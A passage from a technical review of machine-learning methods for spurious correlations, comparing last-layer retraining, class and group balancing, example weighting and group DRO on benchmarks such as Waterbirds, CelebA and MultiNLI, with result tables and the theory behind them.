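Salman and colleagues found that a bias remained when they froze all but the last layer, even when the second dataset was balanced. This seems to conflict with DFR's successes. The experiments used different data and measured different things.

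| Experiment | Second dataset | Size | Measure | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (Kirichenko and colleagues) | backgrounds balanced | about 500 | worst-group accuracy | 74.9% → 92.9% |
| ImageNet backgrounds (Kirichenko and colleagues) | backgrounds random | up to 45,000 | answers that match a misleading background | 14.8% → 11.2% |
| ImageNet textures (Kirichenko and colleagues) | textures replaced | 1.2 million | decisions by shape when shape and texture conflict | 21.4% → 34.0% |
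| Age and gender (Salman and colleagues) | four equal groups | 10,000 | sensitivity to gender, against a network with an unbiased first round | bias remained |

Last-layer retraining greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but where the researchers measured reliance on the spurious feature itself, retraining reduced it only partly or left a detectable bias. Both results can hold for the same network because, as the two-weight example showed, a classifier can get every clearly visible bird right and still respond to the background. The 88.3% worst-group accuracy that DFR reached on CelebA therefore doesn't contradict the bias that remained in the age experiment.

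The texture experiment is the clearest sign of a limit in the frozen features. Its second dataset was a copy of ImageNet with the original textures removed by image processing, so the amount of data was hardly a constraint. A whole network trained on these images decided by shape in 81.4% of cases, compared with 34.0% for a new last layer on features from ordinary ImageNet. But the whole network was less accurate than the retrained last layer on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 60.3% against 65.1%.

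In some of the less successful experiments, including several of Salman and colleagues' tests and those of Lubana and colleagues, the second dataset lacked the spurious feature, so the new layer had little to learn from. Many of Salman and colleagues' tests also moved to a new task, so the frozen features had been trained to recognise other things. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues scored 15 points lower with features from ImageNet than with features trained for hair colour. Salman and colleagues also mostly used a ResNet-18, which passes 512 features to its last layer, a quarter as many as a ResNet-50. A smaller set of features probably leaves fewer ways to separate the core signal from the spurious one.

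Retraining the last layer on a few hundred balanced, held-out examples from the same task is often enough for a large gain in worst-group accuracy. If changing only the spurious feature still alters many of the retrained classifier's predictions, more data for the last layer may help little, and the earlier layers probably need to change too.

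## Class balance, group balance and example weights

Last-layer retraining usually relies on balanced data, and researchers can balance a dataset in three ways. *Subsetting* discards random examples from the larger classes or groups until all are the size of the smallest. *Upsampling* keeps every example but draws from the small classes or groups more often. *Upweighting* draws examples as usual but gives more weight to the loss on the small classes or groups. These names follow LaBonte and colleagues. Other researchers call subsetting "subsampling" or "downsampling", and Idrissi and colleagues call upsampling "reweighting".

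### Four groups, balanced three ways

The Waterbirds training set has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. The table shows what each method does to the four groups. Draws are the average number of times training uses each image per epoch, and weights are relative to landbirds on land.

| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
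| Classes balanced, subsetting: images kept | 1,057 | 56 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Classes balanced, upsampling: draws | 0.65 | 0.65 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Classes balanced, upweighting: weight | 1 | 1 | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| Groups balanced, subsetting: images kept | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Groups balanced, upsampling: draws | 0.34 | 6.5 | 21.4 | 1.13 |
| Groups balanced, upweighting: weight | 1 | 19.0 | 62.5 | 3.31 |

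Balancing the classes does not remove the shortcut. The background still matches the bird in 95% of the data, whether the method balances images, draws or weight. Each minority group then makes up 2.5% of the data, up from 1.2% for waterbirds on land and down from 3.8% for landbirds on water.

Balancing the groups reduces the share of images whose background matches the bird to 50%. But subsetting discards all but 224 of the 4,795 images, and upsampling repeats each image of a waterbird on land about 21 times per epoch, which makes these images easy to memorise.

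Class balancing does more for CelebA, because its minority group belongs to the smaller class. Subsetting keeps all 24,267 blond faces and an equal number of non-blond faces. This raises blond men's share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%, but there are still about 16 blond women for every blond man.

### Simple balancing against more elaborate methods

Idrissi and colleagues compared ERM and four versions of balancing with two more elaborate methods, group DRO and Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. They tuned every method as extensively as ERM and ran each combination of settings five times.

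The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four benchmarks. The "tuned" column uses the settings and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The next column uses those with the highest average validation accuracy, which can be measured without group labels. The last column includes only models trained with very low weight decay and no early stopping.

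| Method | Group labels in training | Tuned | Chosen by average accuracy | Weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 73.5% | 57.9% | 64.1% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 74.1% | 54.4% | 64.2% |
| Class-balanced upsampling | no | 76.2% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Class-balanced subsetting | no | 69.6% | 45.2% | 61.1% |
| Group-balanced upsampling | yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| Group-balanced subsetting | yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
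| Group DRO | yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | 70.2% |

Group DRO had the highest average after tuning, but its lead came entirely from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and the best balancing method scored 69.6%. On the other three benchmarks, group DRO and group-balanced upsampling both averaged 81.3%, and group-balanced subsetting averaged 82.2%. Subsetting was also faster, at 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO.

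Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, where the shortcut helps with only a small part of the data. Removing the shortcut therefore gains little, while group-balanced subsetting discards about 96% of the training pairs. Group DRO can reduce the effect of a mild shortcut without discarding any data.

Group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. With tuned settings, the best method that trains on group labels beat the best one that doesn't by 4.3 points. Choosing models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered every method's score by 10 to 24 points.

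Average accuracy is a poor substitute for worst-group accuracy, but *worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, may be a better one. It also needs no group labels. LaBonte and colleagues found that it led to the same choice of class-balancing method as worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. They used it only to choose how to balance the data, so it might not work as well for choosing learning rates or stopping points.

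### When balancing stops helping or does harm

Idrissi and colleagues' tuned results depend on stopping at the right time. LaBonte and colleagues used standard settings and trained until the network had fitted the training data almost completely. With class-balanced upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell during training until it was no better than without balancing. Their main experiments used ConvNeXt-V2 for images and BERT for text, and they saw the same decline on CelebA with two other image architectures.

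The researchers believe the network overfits the minority group within the smaller class. Upsampling on CelebA draws each image of a blond man about 3.4 times per epoch, or 67 times over 20 epochs. Upweighting gives each blond face 5.7 times the weight of a non-blond face instead of repeating images, with much the same result.

Subsetting avoids this repetition but can discard much of a minority group. On Waterbirds, class-balanced subsetting lowered worst-group accuracy because it cut the landbirds on water from 184 to 56. On CelebA, it was the best method because it discarded no blond men. Subsetting is therefore risky when the larger class contains a small minority group, and someone without group labels may not know whether there is one.

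Idrissi and colleagues advise against class-balanced subsetting altogether. In their CivilComments experiments, it scored 51.2%, ten points below ERM. They suggest subsetting may discard too many examples from the worst group. That explanation fits Waterbirds better than CivilComments, where subsetting keeps every toxic comment and about 11,600 non-toxic comments that mention an identity.

LaBonte and colleagues propose a mixture of the two methods. It first discards examples from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, then upsamples the smaller class until the classes are balanced. With a ratio of 2:1 on Waterbirds, it keeps about 111 of the 184 landbirds on water and draws each waterbird twice as often as each remaining landbird.

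This ratio gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. On CivilComments, a 3:1 ratio gave 77.6%, higher than all three pure methods. On CelebA, the mixture made the collapse less severe but did not beat subsetting, which scored 74.1%. The gain on Waterbirds is small for an average over three runs, so the mixture's main benefit may be that it is less likely to fail badly.

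### Why weights can stop mattering

A longer line of research suggests that example weights lose their effect once a network fits all its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the networks labelled "dog", but after 1,000 epochs they no longer had any clear relation to it.

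Networks trained with different weightings also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the weightings gave the same label to a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine networks, which slightly favours the first figure.

The effect of weighting can take a long time to fade. People typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but on a paraphrase task the predictions of the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Weight decay and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. When Byrd and Lipton discarded training images from one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and weighting the loss to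 compensate did not shift them back.

These experiments weighted classes rather than groups. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of how the effect of weighting fades. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion as Byrd and Lipton.

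Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training, as they do in group DRO. The argument is simplest for a linear model with the squared loss. If qᵢ is the weight of example i, each step of size η changes the model's weights by

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,(y_i-\theta_t\cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

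As in the overlap argument, the total change is always a combination of the n training inputs. If these inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all n labels exactly. The example weights affect only how quickly the model reaches that combination.

The small last layer from the discussion of held-out data, with its bird, background and memory features, shows how this can hurt a minority. Suppose we train it from zero on one ordinary image and one minority image. The table shows the margin on a new minority image, which has no memory feature, for three ways of dividing the weight between the two training images.

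| Weight on the minority image | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.37 | −0.18 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Extra weight on the minority image helps a lot at first, because it makes the classifier use the bird before it learns to use the background. As training continues, the classifier also fits the ordinary image and relies more on the background again. A margin as small as 0.11 could easily turn negative for a bird that is hard to see.

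When a linear classifier can separate the training data, its weights never converge under the log loss, because larger weights always lower the loss further. But their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, which again doesn't depend on how the examples are weighted.

Zhai and colleagues' results rest on several conditions:

- The model is linear or an extremely wide, fully connected network, which behaves almost like a linear model.
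- Training continues until the model fits the data, without early stopping.
- Every example keeps some weight, and the weights settle down over time.
- Any penalty on large weights is too weak to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

The networks in most experiments on minority groups don't meet the first condition, so the theory is only a guide to how they behave. Idrissi and colleagues' results with weak regularisation are a more realistic test. Group-balanced upsampling kept a lead of only 2.3 points over ERM, while group-balanced subsetting kept a lead of 13.2. Group DRO still led by 6.1 points, so its weights had less effect but still some. In the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues found, worst-group accuracy fell back to roughly the level of unbalanced training, which also fits the theory.

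Early stopping explains how upsampling can do well despite this. The upsampled Waterbirds model that Idrissi and colleagues selected had the highest weight decay they tried and stopped after 3 of 360 epochs. By then, training had drawn each waterbird on land more than 60 times but had never used about a third of the landbirds on land, so upsampling with such early stopping is partly a form of subsetting.

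The theory implies that if the first round of training has fitted every example exactly, a second round on the same examples with new weights has no errors to correct. The model would not change under the squared loss, and although small gradients remain under the log loss, in a linear model they lead to the same boundary as before. A second round therefore needs new examples, a smaller set of old ones, strong regularisation or a different loss. Zhai and colleagues suggest losses that demand wider margins for small groups.

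### Why discarding data can help

In the example with two training images, every ordinary image is the same, so discarding some would change nothing either. Real images vary, and a large group contains more extreme cases than a small one. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) use these extremes to answer the question in their title, *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*

A maximum-margin boundary depends only on the training examples nearest to it. Suppose a single feature separates two classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The most extreme of 10,000 examples typically lies 3.85 from the centre of its class, while the most extreme of 100 lies only 2.51 away. The boundary runs halfway between these extremes, so it sits 0.67 closer to the small class than it should. If the ideal boundary is 4 from each centre, the small class's error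 rate rises from about 0.003% to 0.04%. Discarding 9,900 examples from the large class moves the boundary back to the middle, on average.

With imbalanced groups, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. If the large groups have outliers that lie closer to the boundary than any minority example, the classifier learns the same boundary as it would without the minority and relies on the spurious feature. Discarding data from the large groups removes most of these outliers. The boundary doesn't tilt this way if the features are uniformly distributed, because large and small groups then extend almost equally far.

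Chaudhuri and colleagues tested their theory by retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on group-balanced subsets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were similar when the layer received only the four directions that carry about 99% of the variation in the features. Their plots of the features showed distributions with tails, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't isolate the tails as the cause. Chaudhuri and colleagues say only that the tails might contribute.

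### Weights in a small last layer

Example weights keep their effect when the model can't fit all its training data, because it then has to trade errors on some examples against errors on others. A last layer retrained on enough examples often can't fit them all. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes advantage of this by learning a separate weight for each example. The method penalizes large parameters in the last layer, which gives the layer a single best solution, and then calculates how that solution would change if one example counted for slightly more.

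If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, an increase in the weight of example i changes the loss on a group g at the rate

$$-\,\nabla L_g^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i .$$

The method raises the weights of examples that help the groups with high losses. It needs group labels only for the small dataset on which it measures these losses. It improved worst-group accuracy by an average of one point over the best earlier method that used as many group labels.

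Even in a last layer, the obvious weights can be too small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied two classes of bell-shaped data, where π is the share of the smaller class and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. With the squared loss, the weight on the smaller class that makes the two error rates equal is

$$\rho=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

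The first term is the ratio of the class sizes, which is the usual weight. When the smaller class makes up 20% of the data (π = 0.2) and there are five examples per feature (δ = 0.2), the usual weight is 4 but the formula gives 7. If δ is above 2π, no weight makes the error rates equal, because the layer has too many features for so few minority examples.

Subsetting does worse than weighting in this setting. With the same class sizes and a distance of 4 standard deviations between the class centres, the formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% after subsetting, which leaves only two examples per feature. Chaudhuri and colleagues found the opposite, but they assume the model can separate its training data, while Stromberg and colleagues assume there are too many examples for that. Whether to weight or discard examples therefore depends largely on whether the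 layer can fit all of them.

On photographs, Stromberg and colleagues found that most of the variation in the features lay in two or three directions, so they used that number in the formula instead of the full number of features. For recognising straight hair in CelebA, this gives a weight of 5.3 with 20 examples and 3.8 with 1,000. With 20 examples, the heavier weight did much better than the usual one. The study balances classes only, so we don't yet know how well the formula works for groups that share a label.

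### Whether equal groups are the best target

Equal groups remove the correlation between the label and the spurious feature, but they don't guarantee the highest worst-group accuracy. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy, averaged equally over four groups, that a linear classifier would have after training on each of 117,649 mixes of those groups. Equal groups scored 92.1%. The best tenth of the mixes all scored at least 91.8%, and some of them were far from balanced.

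This calculation assumes unlimited data and picks the linear classifier that is most accurate on the training mix, so training on equal groups gives the best possible score when the classifier is tested on equal groups. The theory shows that near-balance is often good enough, which matters when minority examples are expensive to collect.

Pan and colleagues also trained real networks on 343 mixes for each of four datasets, and some unbalanced mixes scored higher than the balanced one. Some of these higher scores are probably due to luck, since the best of 343 scores tends to be higher than any single score.

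They use their theory to decide which groups to add to or cut. From three imbalanced starting points, this raised accuracy faster than moving straight towards equal groups. In one test on artificial bird images, upsampling to equal groups left worst-group accuracy at 36.6%, slightly below the 37.6% without balancing. Upsampling towards the mix they chose using the theory raised it to 54.1%. Their subsetting results are harder to use because the reported worst-group accuracy for the balanced version, 83.7%, is higher than the reported average over groups, 77.7%, which is impossible.

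Pan and colleagues credit Qiao and colleagues with observing that exact balance can be suboptimal, and they found that DFR kept its worst-group accuracy when its second dataset followed their recommended mix instead of equal groups. In one *MixMax* (2024) experiment, mixtures optimised for the worst group matched or beat balanced data in every setting, though the models were decision trees, not neural networks.

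Groups with equal numbers of examples can still have unequal error rates, because some groups are harder to classify than others. Suppose two groups with different labels are centred at −3 and 3, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. If both have equal weight, the boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 1.3% of the narrow group and 3.0% of the wide one. Giving the wide group twice the weight moves the boundary so that both error rates are 2.3%.

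LaBonte and colleagues found that minority groups usually have the wider spread within their class, so this example would support giving them more than an equal share. On MultiNLI, however, the best mix in Hill and colleagues' experiments had more majority than minority examples. Equal groups are a sensible starting point, but whether to raise or lower the minority share from there depends on the dataset, and finding out requires a validation set with group labels.

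## Training for the worst-off known group

Group DRO adjusts each group's weight during training, giving more weight to the groups with the highest current losses, whereas balancing fixes the weights before training starts. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to spurious correlations in 2019 and found that it often does little for a large network unless something stops the network from fitting every training example.

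### The objective

If group g has n_g training examples, group DRO looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Under ERM, a low loss on a large group can offset a high loss on a small one. Training for the worst-off group counts only the highest group loss, whatever that group's size.

If a network uses only the background, ERM trains it to 95% confidence in the background, which gives the minority groups a loss of 3.0. Group DRO would instead train it to 50% confidence, where it ignores the background, because the highest group loss is smallest there, at 0.693 for every group. To lower all four losses below 0.693, a network has to use the bird.

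Minimising the highest group loss also prepares the network for any mix of these groups, because the average loss on a mix can't exceed the loss of its worst group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* presents group DRO as a special case of a broader method that prepares the network for a chosen set of possible test distributions. The broader method can work without group labels, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that it may prepare the network for implausible distributions.

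### How the weights change

The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, and these weights add up to 1. Each step has four parts:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that example and η is a step size.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum.
4. Move the network's weights against the gradient of the loss, by an amount proportional to q_g.

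In practice each step uses a batch of examples, so it can update several groups at once. If L_g is the average loss of group g in the batch, the update is

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}} .$$

The table shows an example with made-up losses. All four groups start with a weight of 25%, and η is 0.1, the value Idrissi and colleagues used. The last two columns show the results if the losses stay the same.

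| Group | Weight in ERM | Loss | Multiplier | After 1 update | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 0.1 | 1.010 | 23.2% | 9.2% | under 0.1% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 0.8 | 1.083 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 2.0 | 1.221 | 28.1% | 61.2% | 99.7% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 0.3 | 1.030 | 23.7% | 11.2% | under 0.1% |

One update changes the weights little, but the multipliers compound. In real training the losses would change too, because the network improves on waterbirds on land as they gain weight. Eventually another group has a higher loss and starts to gain weight instead. The weights settle only when every group that still has weight has the same loss.

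Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which focused at each step on the group with the worst average loss, was unstable in some settings. Their version shifts its focus between groups gradually and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of epochs. For convex losses, which have no suboptimal minima where training could get stuck, they prove that the gap between the worst-group loss and its best possible value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T after T steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex.

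### Why regularisation decides the outcome

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO under three conditions, using a ResNet-50 for the image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT for the text dataset, MultiNLI. In the standard condition, they trained for 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. In the second, they raised weight decay from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. In the third, they stopped after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. Each cell gives ERM's accuracy first and group DRO's second.

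| Condition | Benchmark | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% / 100.0% | 60.0% / 76.9% | 97.3% / 97.4% |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9% / 100.0% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 94.8% / 94.7% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9% / 99.0% | 65.7% / 66.4% | 82.5% / 82.0% |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 35.7% / 97.5% | 21.3% / 84.6% | 95.7% / 96.6% |
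| Strong weight decay | CelebA | 40.4% / 93.4% | 37.8% / 86.7% | 95.8% / 93.5% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% / 74.2% | 6.7% / 86.0% | 93.8% / 93.2% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% / 85.1% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 94.6% / 91.8% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% / 83.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% | 82.8% / 81.4% |

In the standard condition, both methods fitted almost every training example in every group. On test data, group DRO was still 17 points ahead on Waterbirds, but it brought no improvement on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brought no improvement in this condition, which is not true of Waterbirds. The group weights may have influenced what the network learned before it fitted the training data.

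Once a network fits every example, even the highest group loss is close to zero, so the objective has little room to improve. If every group loss is below 0.001, a thousand updates with η = 0.1 change the ratio between two group weights by at most 11%. Zhai and colleagues describe the same limit theoretically for linear models.

Strong weight decay prevents the network from fitting every training example, and the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With ERM, the errors were concentrated in the minority. On Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of its worst group's training images correctly, and its worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, so regularisation alone made the problem worse. Group DRO classified at least 97.5% of the training images in every group correctly and kept most of that accuracy on new images.

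In the strong weight decay condition, Sagawa and colleagues also cut the learning rate to keep training stable, to a hundredth of its standard value on Waterbirds and a tenth on CelebA. Both methods used the same rates, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them, but the lower rates may account for some of the difference between the strong weight decay and standard conditions.

Different models also need different kinds of regularisation. Stronger weight decay did not help BERT at any of the seven strengths that Sagawa and colleagues tried, but early stopping did. In Idrissi and colleagues' later search, the best group DRO model for Waterbirds combined strong weight decay with stopping after 6 of 360 epochs. The best for CelebA used the weakest weight decay in the search and stopped after about 15 of 60 epochs.

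### Allowing for group size

Even with strong weight decay, small groups lose more accuracy on new data than large ones. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for waterbirds on land and 1.0 point for landbirds on land. Equal training losses would therefore still leave the small group worse off in testing. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding a term to each group's loss that grows as the group gets smaller:

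$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\;\left\{\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

On Waterbirds, C = 2 gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, the measure used to choose C. This setting adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. For the two totals to be equal, the small group's actual loss must be 0.23 lower than the large group's. The term would have no effect in ERM because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

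With strong weight decay, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7% on Waterbirds but hardly changed on CelebA. Without the adjustment, group DRO had a higher average on Waterbirds than ERM with the same weight decay, so most of the loss in average accuracy there came from the extra protection for small groups. With C = 4, accuracy improved further on the small groups but fell on the large ones.

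### Group DRO and plain reweighting

Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the group DRO solution also minimises the loss under some fixed weighting of the groups. But the proof doesn't provide the weights, and they need not balance the groups. In the earlier example of a narrow and a wide group, someone had to work out that the wide group needed double weight. Group DRO would search for suitable weights during training, although it would equalise the groups' losses rather than their error rates.

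Without convexity, there may be no fixed group weights that lead to the same solution as group DRO. Suppose a network can end up in one of three states. Its losses on two groups are 0 and 1 in the first state, 0.6 and 0.6 in the second, and 1 and 0 in the third. Group DRO selects the second state because its highest loss is only 0.6. No fixed weighting selects it, because with weights that sum to 1 its weighted loss is always 0.6, while at least one of the other states has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample. If both losses in the second state were 0.4, as they could be with a convex loss, equal weights would select it.

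The two methods often have similar worst-group accuracies in experiments, as the table shows. Average accuracies are in brackets, and all the upsampling is group-balanced.

| Benchmark | ERM (Sagawa) | Upsampling (Sagawa) | Group DRO (Sagawa) | Upsampling (Idrissi) | Group DRO (Idrissi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 84.3% | 86.9% |
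| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.6% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | | | | 72.0% | 69.9% |

In Sagawa and colleagues' tests, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points over ERM and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Upsampling achieved most of the worst-group gain on the two image benchmarks, and on Waterbirds it lowered average accuracy less than group DRO did.

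MultiNLI is the clear exception in both studies. Upsampling draws each entailment pair with a negation word about 23 times per epoch, and Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this overemphasises the rare group at the expense of the others. Their group DRO algorithm also draws from all groups equally often, but it can take smaller steps for a group whose loss is already low. Idrissi and colleagues give an example of a contradiction with no negation word. One sentence mentions "remembering" who brought the coffee, and the other says the speaker forgot who prepared it. Their group DRO model classified this pair correctly, while the two models trained on balanced groups did not. They chose the example by hand, so it illustrates a possible advantage but doesn't show how often it occurs.

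Newer comparisons show a similar pattern, though the scores depend heavily on the set-up. Park and colleagues list worst-group accuracies from a 2023 benchmark in which group DRO scored 78.6% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA, while plain resampling scored 77.7% and 87.4%. Group DRO's Waterbirds score is almost 13 points below the one Sagawa and colleagues reported. Park and colleagues' own method, which adds a penalty on spurious features to a worst-group loss, reached 91.2% and 91.4%. Researchers still use group DRO as a reference point. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, a 2026 paper on training without group labels, includes it as the comparison method with full access to those labels.

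### First round or second round

Most experiments start from a pretrained network and use group DRO instead of ERM in the first round of training. Retraining the last layer afterwards adds little. Izmailov and colleagues found that last-layer retraining also brings ERM networks close to the accuracy of group DRO networks, so someone who already has an ERM network and a few hundred balanced held-out examples may gain little by starting again with group DRO.

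Delzer and Bender tested group DRO as a second round of training in their 2026 reproducibility study. They first trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM on each of nine small datasets, then applied group DRO to all layers, using the same images. Eight of the datasets had 800 training images, with only eight in each minority group. Some of these datasets had two minority groups ("symmetric") and others had one ("asymmetric").

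For comparison, they applied DFR to the same networks, using a balanced subset of the training images. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with the unweighted average over the four groups in brackets.

| Task and spurious feature | First round only | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background (symmetric) | 1.8% (51.1%) | 4.8% (52.1%) | 50.3% (61.3%) |
| Brightness of a square; background (asymmetric) | 12.0% (68.1%) | 50.0% (73.9%) | 58.8% (77.1%) |
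| Smiling; watermark (symmetric) | 7.3% (51.3%) | 34.1% (57.5%) | 4.8% (56.3%) |
| Smiling; watermark (asymmetric) | 1.0% (59.4%) | 1.5% (58.2%) | 42.7% (64.0%) |
| Blond hair; gender (symmetric) | 38.2% (72.7%) | 35.8% (73.1%) | 39.4% (73.0%) |
| Blond hair; gender (asymmetric) | 40.6% (76.2%) | 41.8% (76.9%) | 43.0% (77.2%) |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital (symmetric) | 9.2% (55.3%) | 23.0% (63.2%) | 53.9% (72.6%) |
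| Cancer in tissue; hospital (asymmetric) | 42.1% (75.4%) | 60.5% (81.8%) | 75.6% (81.0%) |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 48.1% (72.5%) | 70.8% (82.7%) | 66.7% (79.2%) |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR on seven of the nine datasets. Delzer and Bender write that DFR had higher average group accuracy on only three datasets, but in their results it did so on four. They attribute group DRO's advantage to its use of all the training data and its ability to change every layer.

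Delzer and Bender acknowledge that the comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. On eight of the datasets it had only 32 images to learn from, and in most cases the first-round network already classified all of them correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues, who had about 500 held-out images for Waterbirds, found that DFR matched group DRO.

Group DRO also had little training signal, because the first-round network had usually fitted all its training images. Group DRO often needed several hundred epochs, and sometimes more than a thousand. Delzer and Bender used strong weight decay, which probably had to shrink the network's weights until some errors reappeared before the group weights could have much effect. A second round on held-out data would avoid this problem, but they did not test one.

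The small loss can't explain every failure. On the symmetric watermark dataset, the first-round network classified only 12.5% of its worst group's training images correctly, leaving plenty of error to correct. Group DRO still ended at 4.8%, lower than before the second round. Delzer and Bender chose each final model using only two validation images per minority group, so a single image could change a group's measured accuracy by 50 points. The overall pattern is therefore more informative than any single row.

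Averaged over the nine datasets, worst-group accuracy rose from 22% after the first round to 36% with DFR and 48% with group DRO. A method that uses the same group labels to penalise sensitivity to the spurious feature averaged 61%. The best method, which adds computer-generated images that change the spurious feature but not the correct label, averaged 63%. It doesn't need group labels, but it used a reference network trained on balanced data as a stand-in for a human expert.

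### When the group labels are wrong

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, though the trained network needs none when it classifies new ones.

Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even when the group labels are only approximate. In a test on CelebA with strong weight decay, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling. Combined with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is probably a close substitute for gender in these photographs, so the result is little evidence of how well group DRO works when labels are wrong at random.

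Delzer and Bender tried inferring group labels automatically by clustering heat maps of the first-round network's decisions. They couldn't obtain usable labels on four of the nine datasets, including both versions of the blond-hair task. On the other five, they repeated the second round with the inferred labels and measured worst-group accuracy with the true ones.

| Dataset | First round only | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, inferred labels |
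|---|---|---|---|
| Square (symmetric) | 1.8% | 50.3% | 49.0% |
| Square (asymmetric) | 12.0% | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| Smiling (symmetric) | 7.3% | 4.8% | 40.8% |
| Cancer (asymmetric) | 42.1% | 75.6% | 38.6% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 59.3% |

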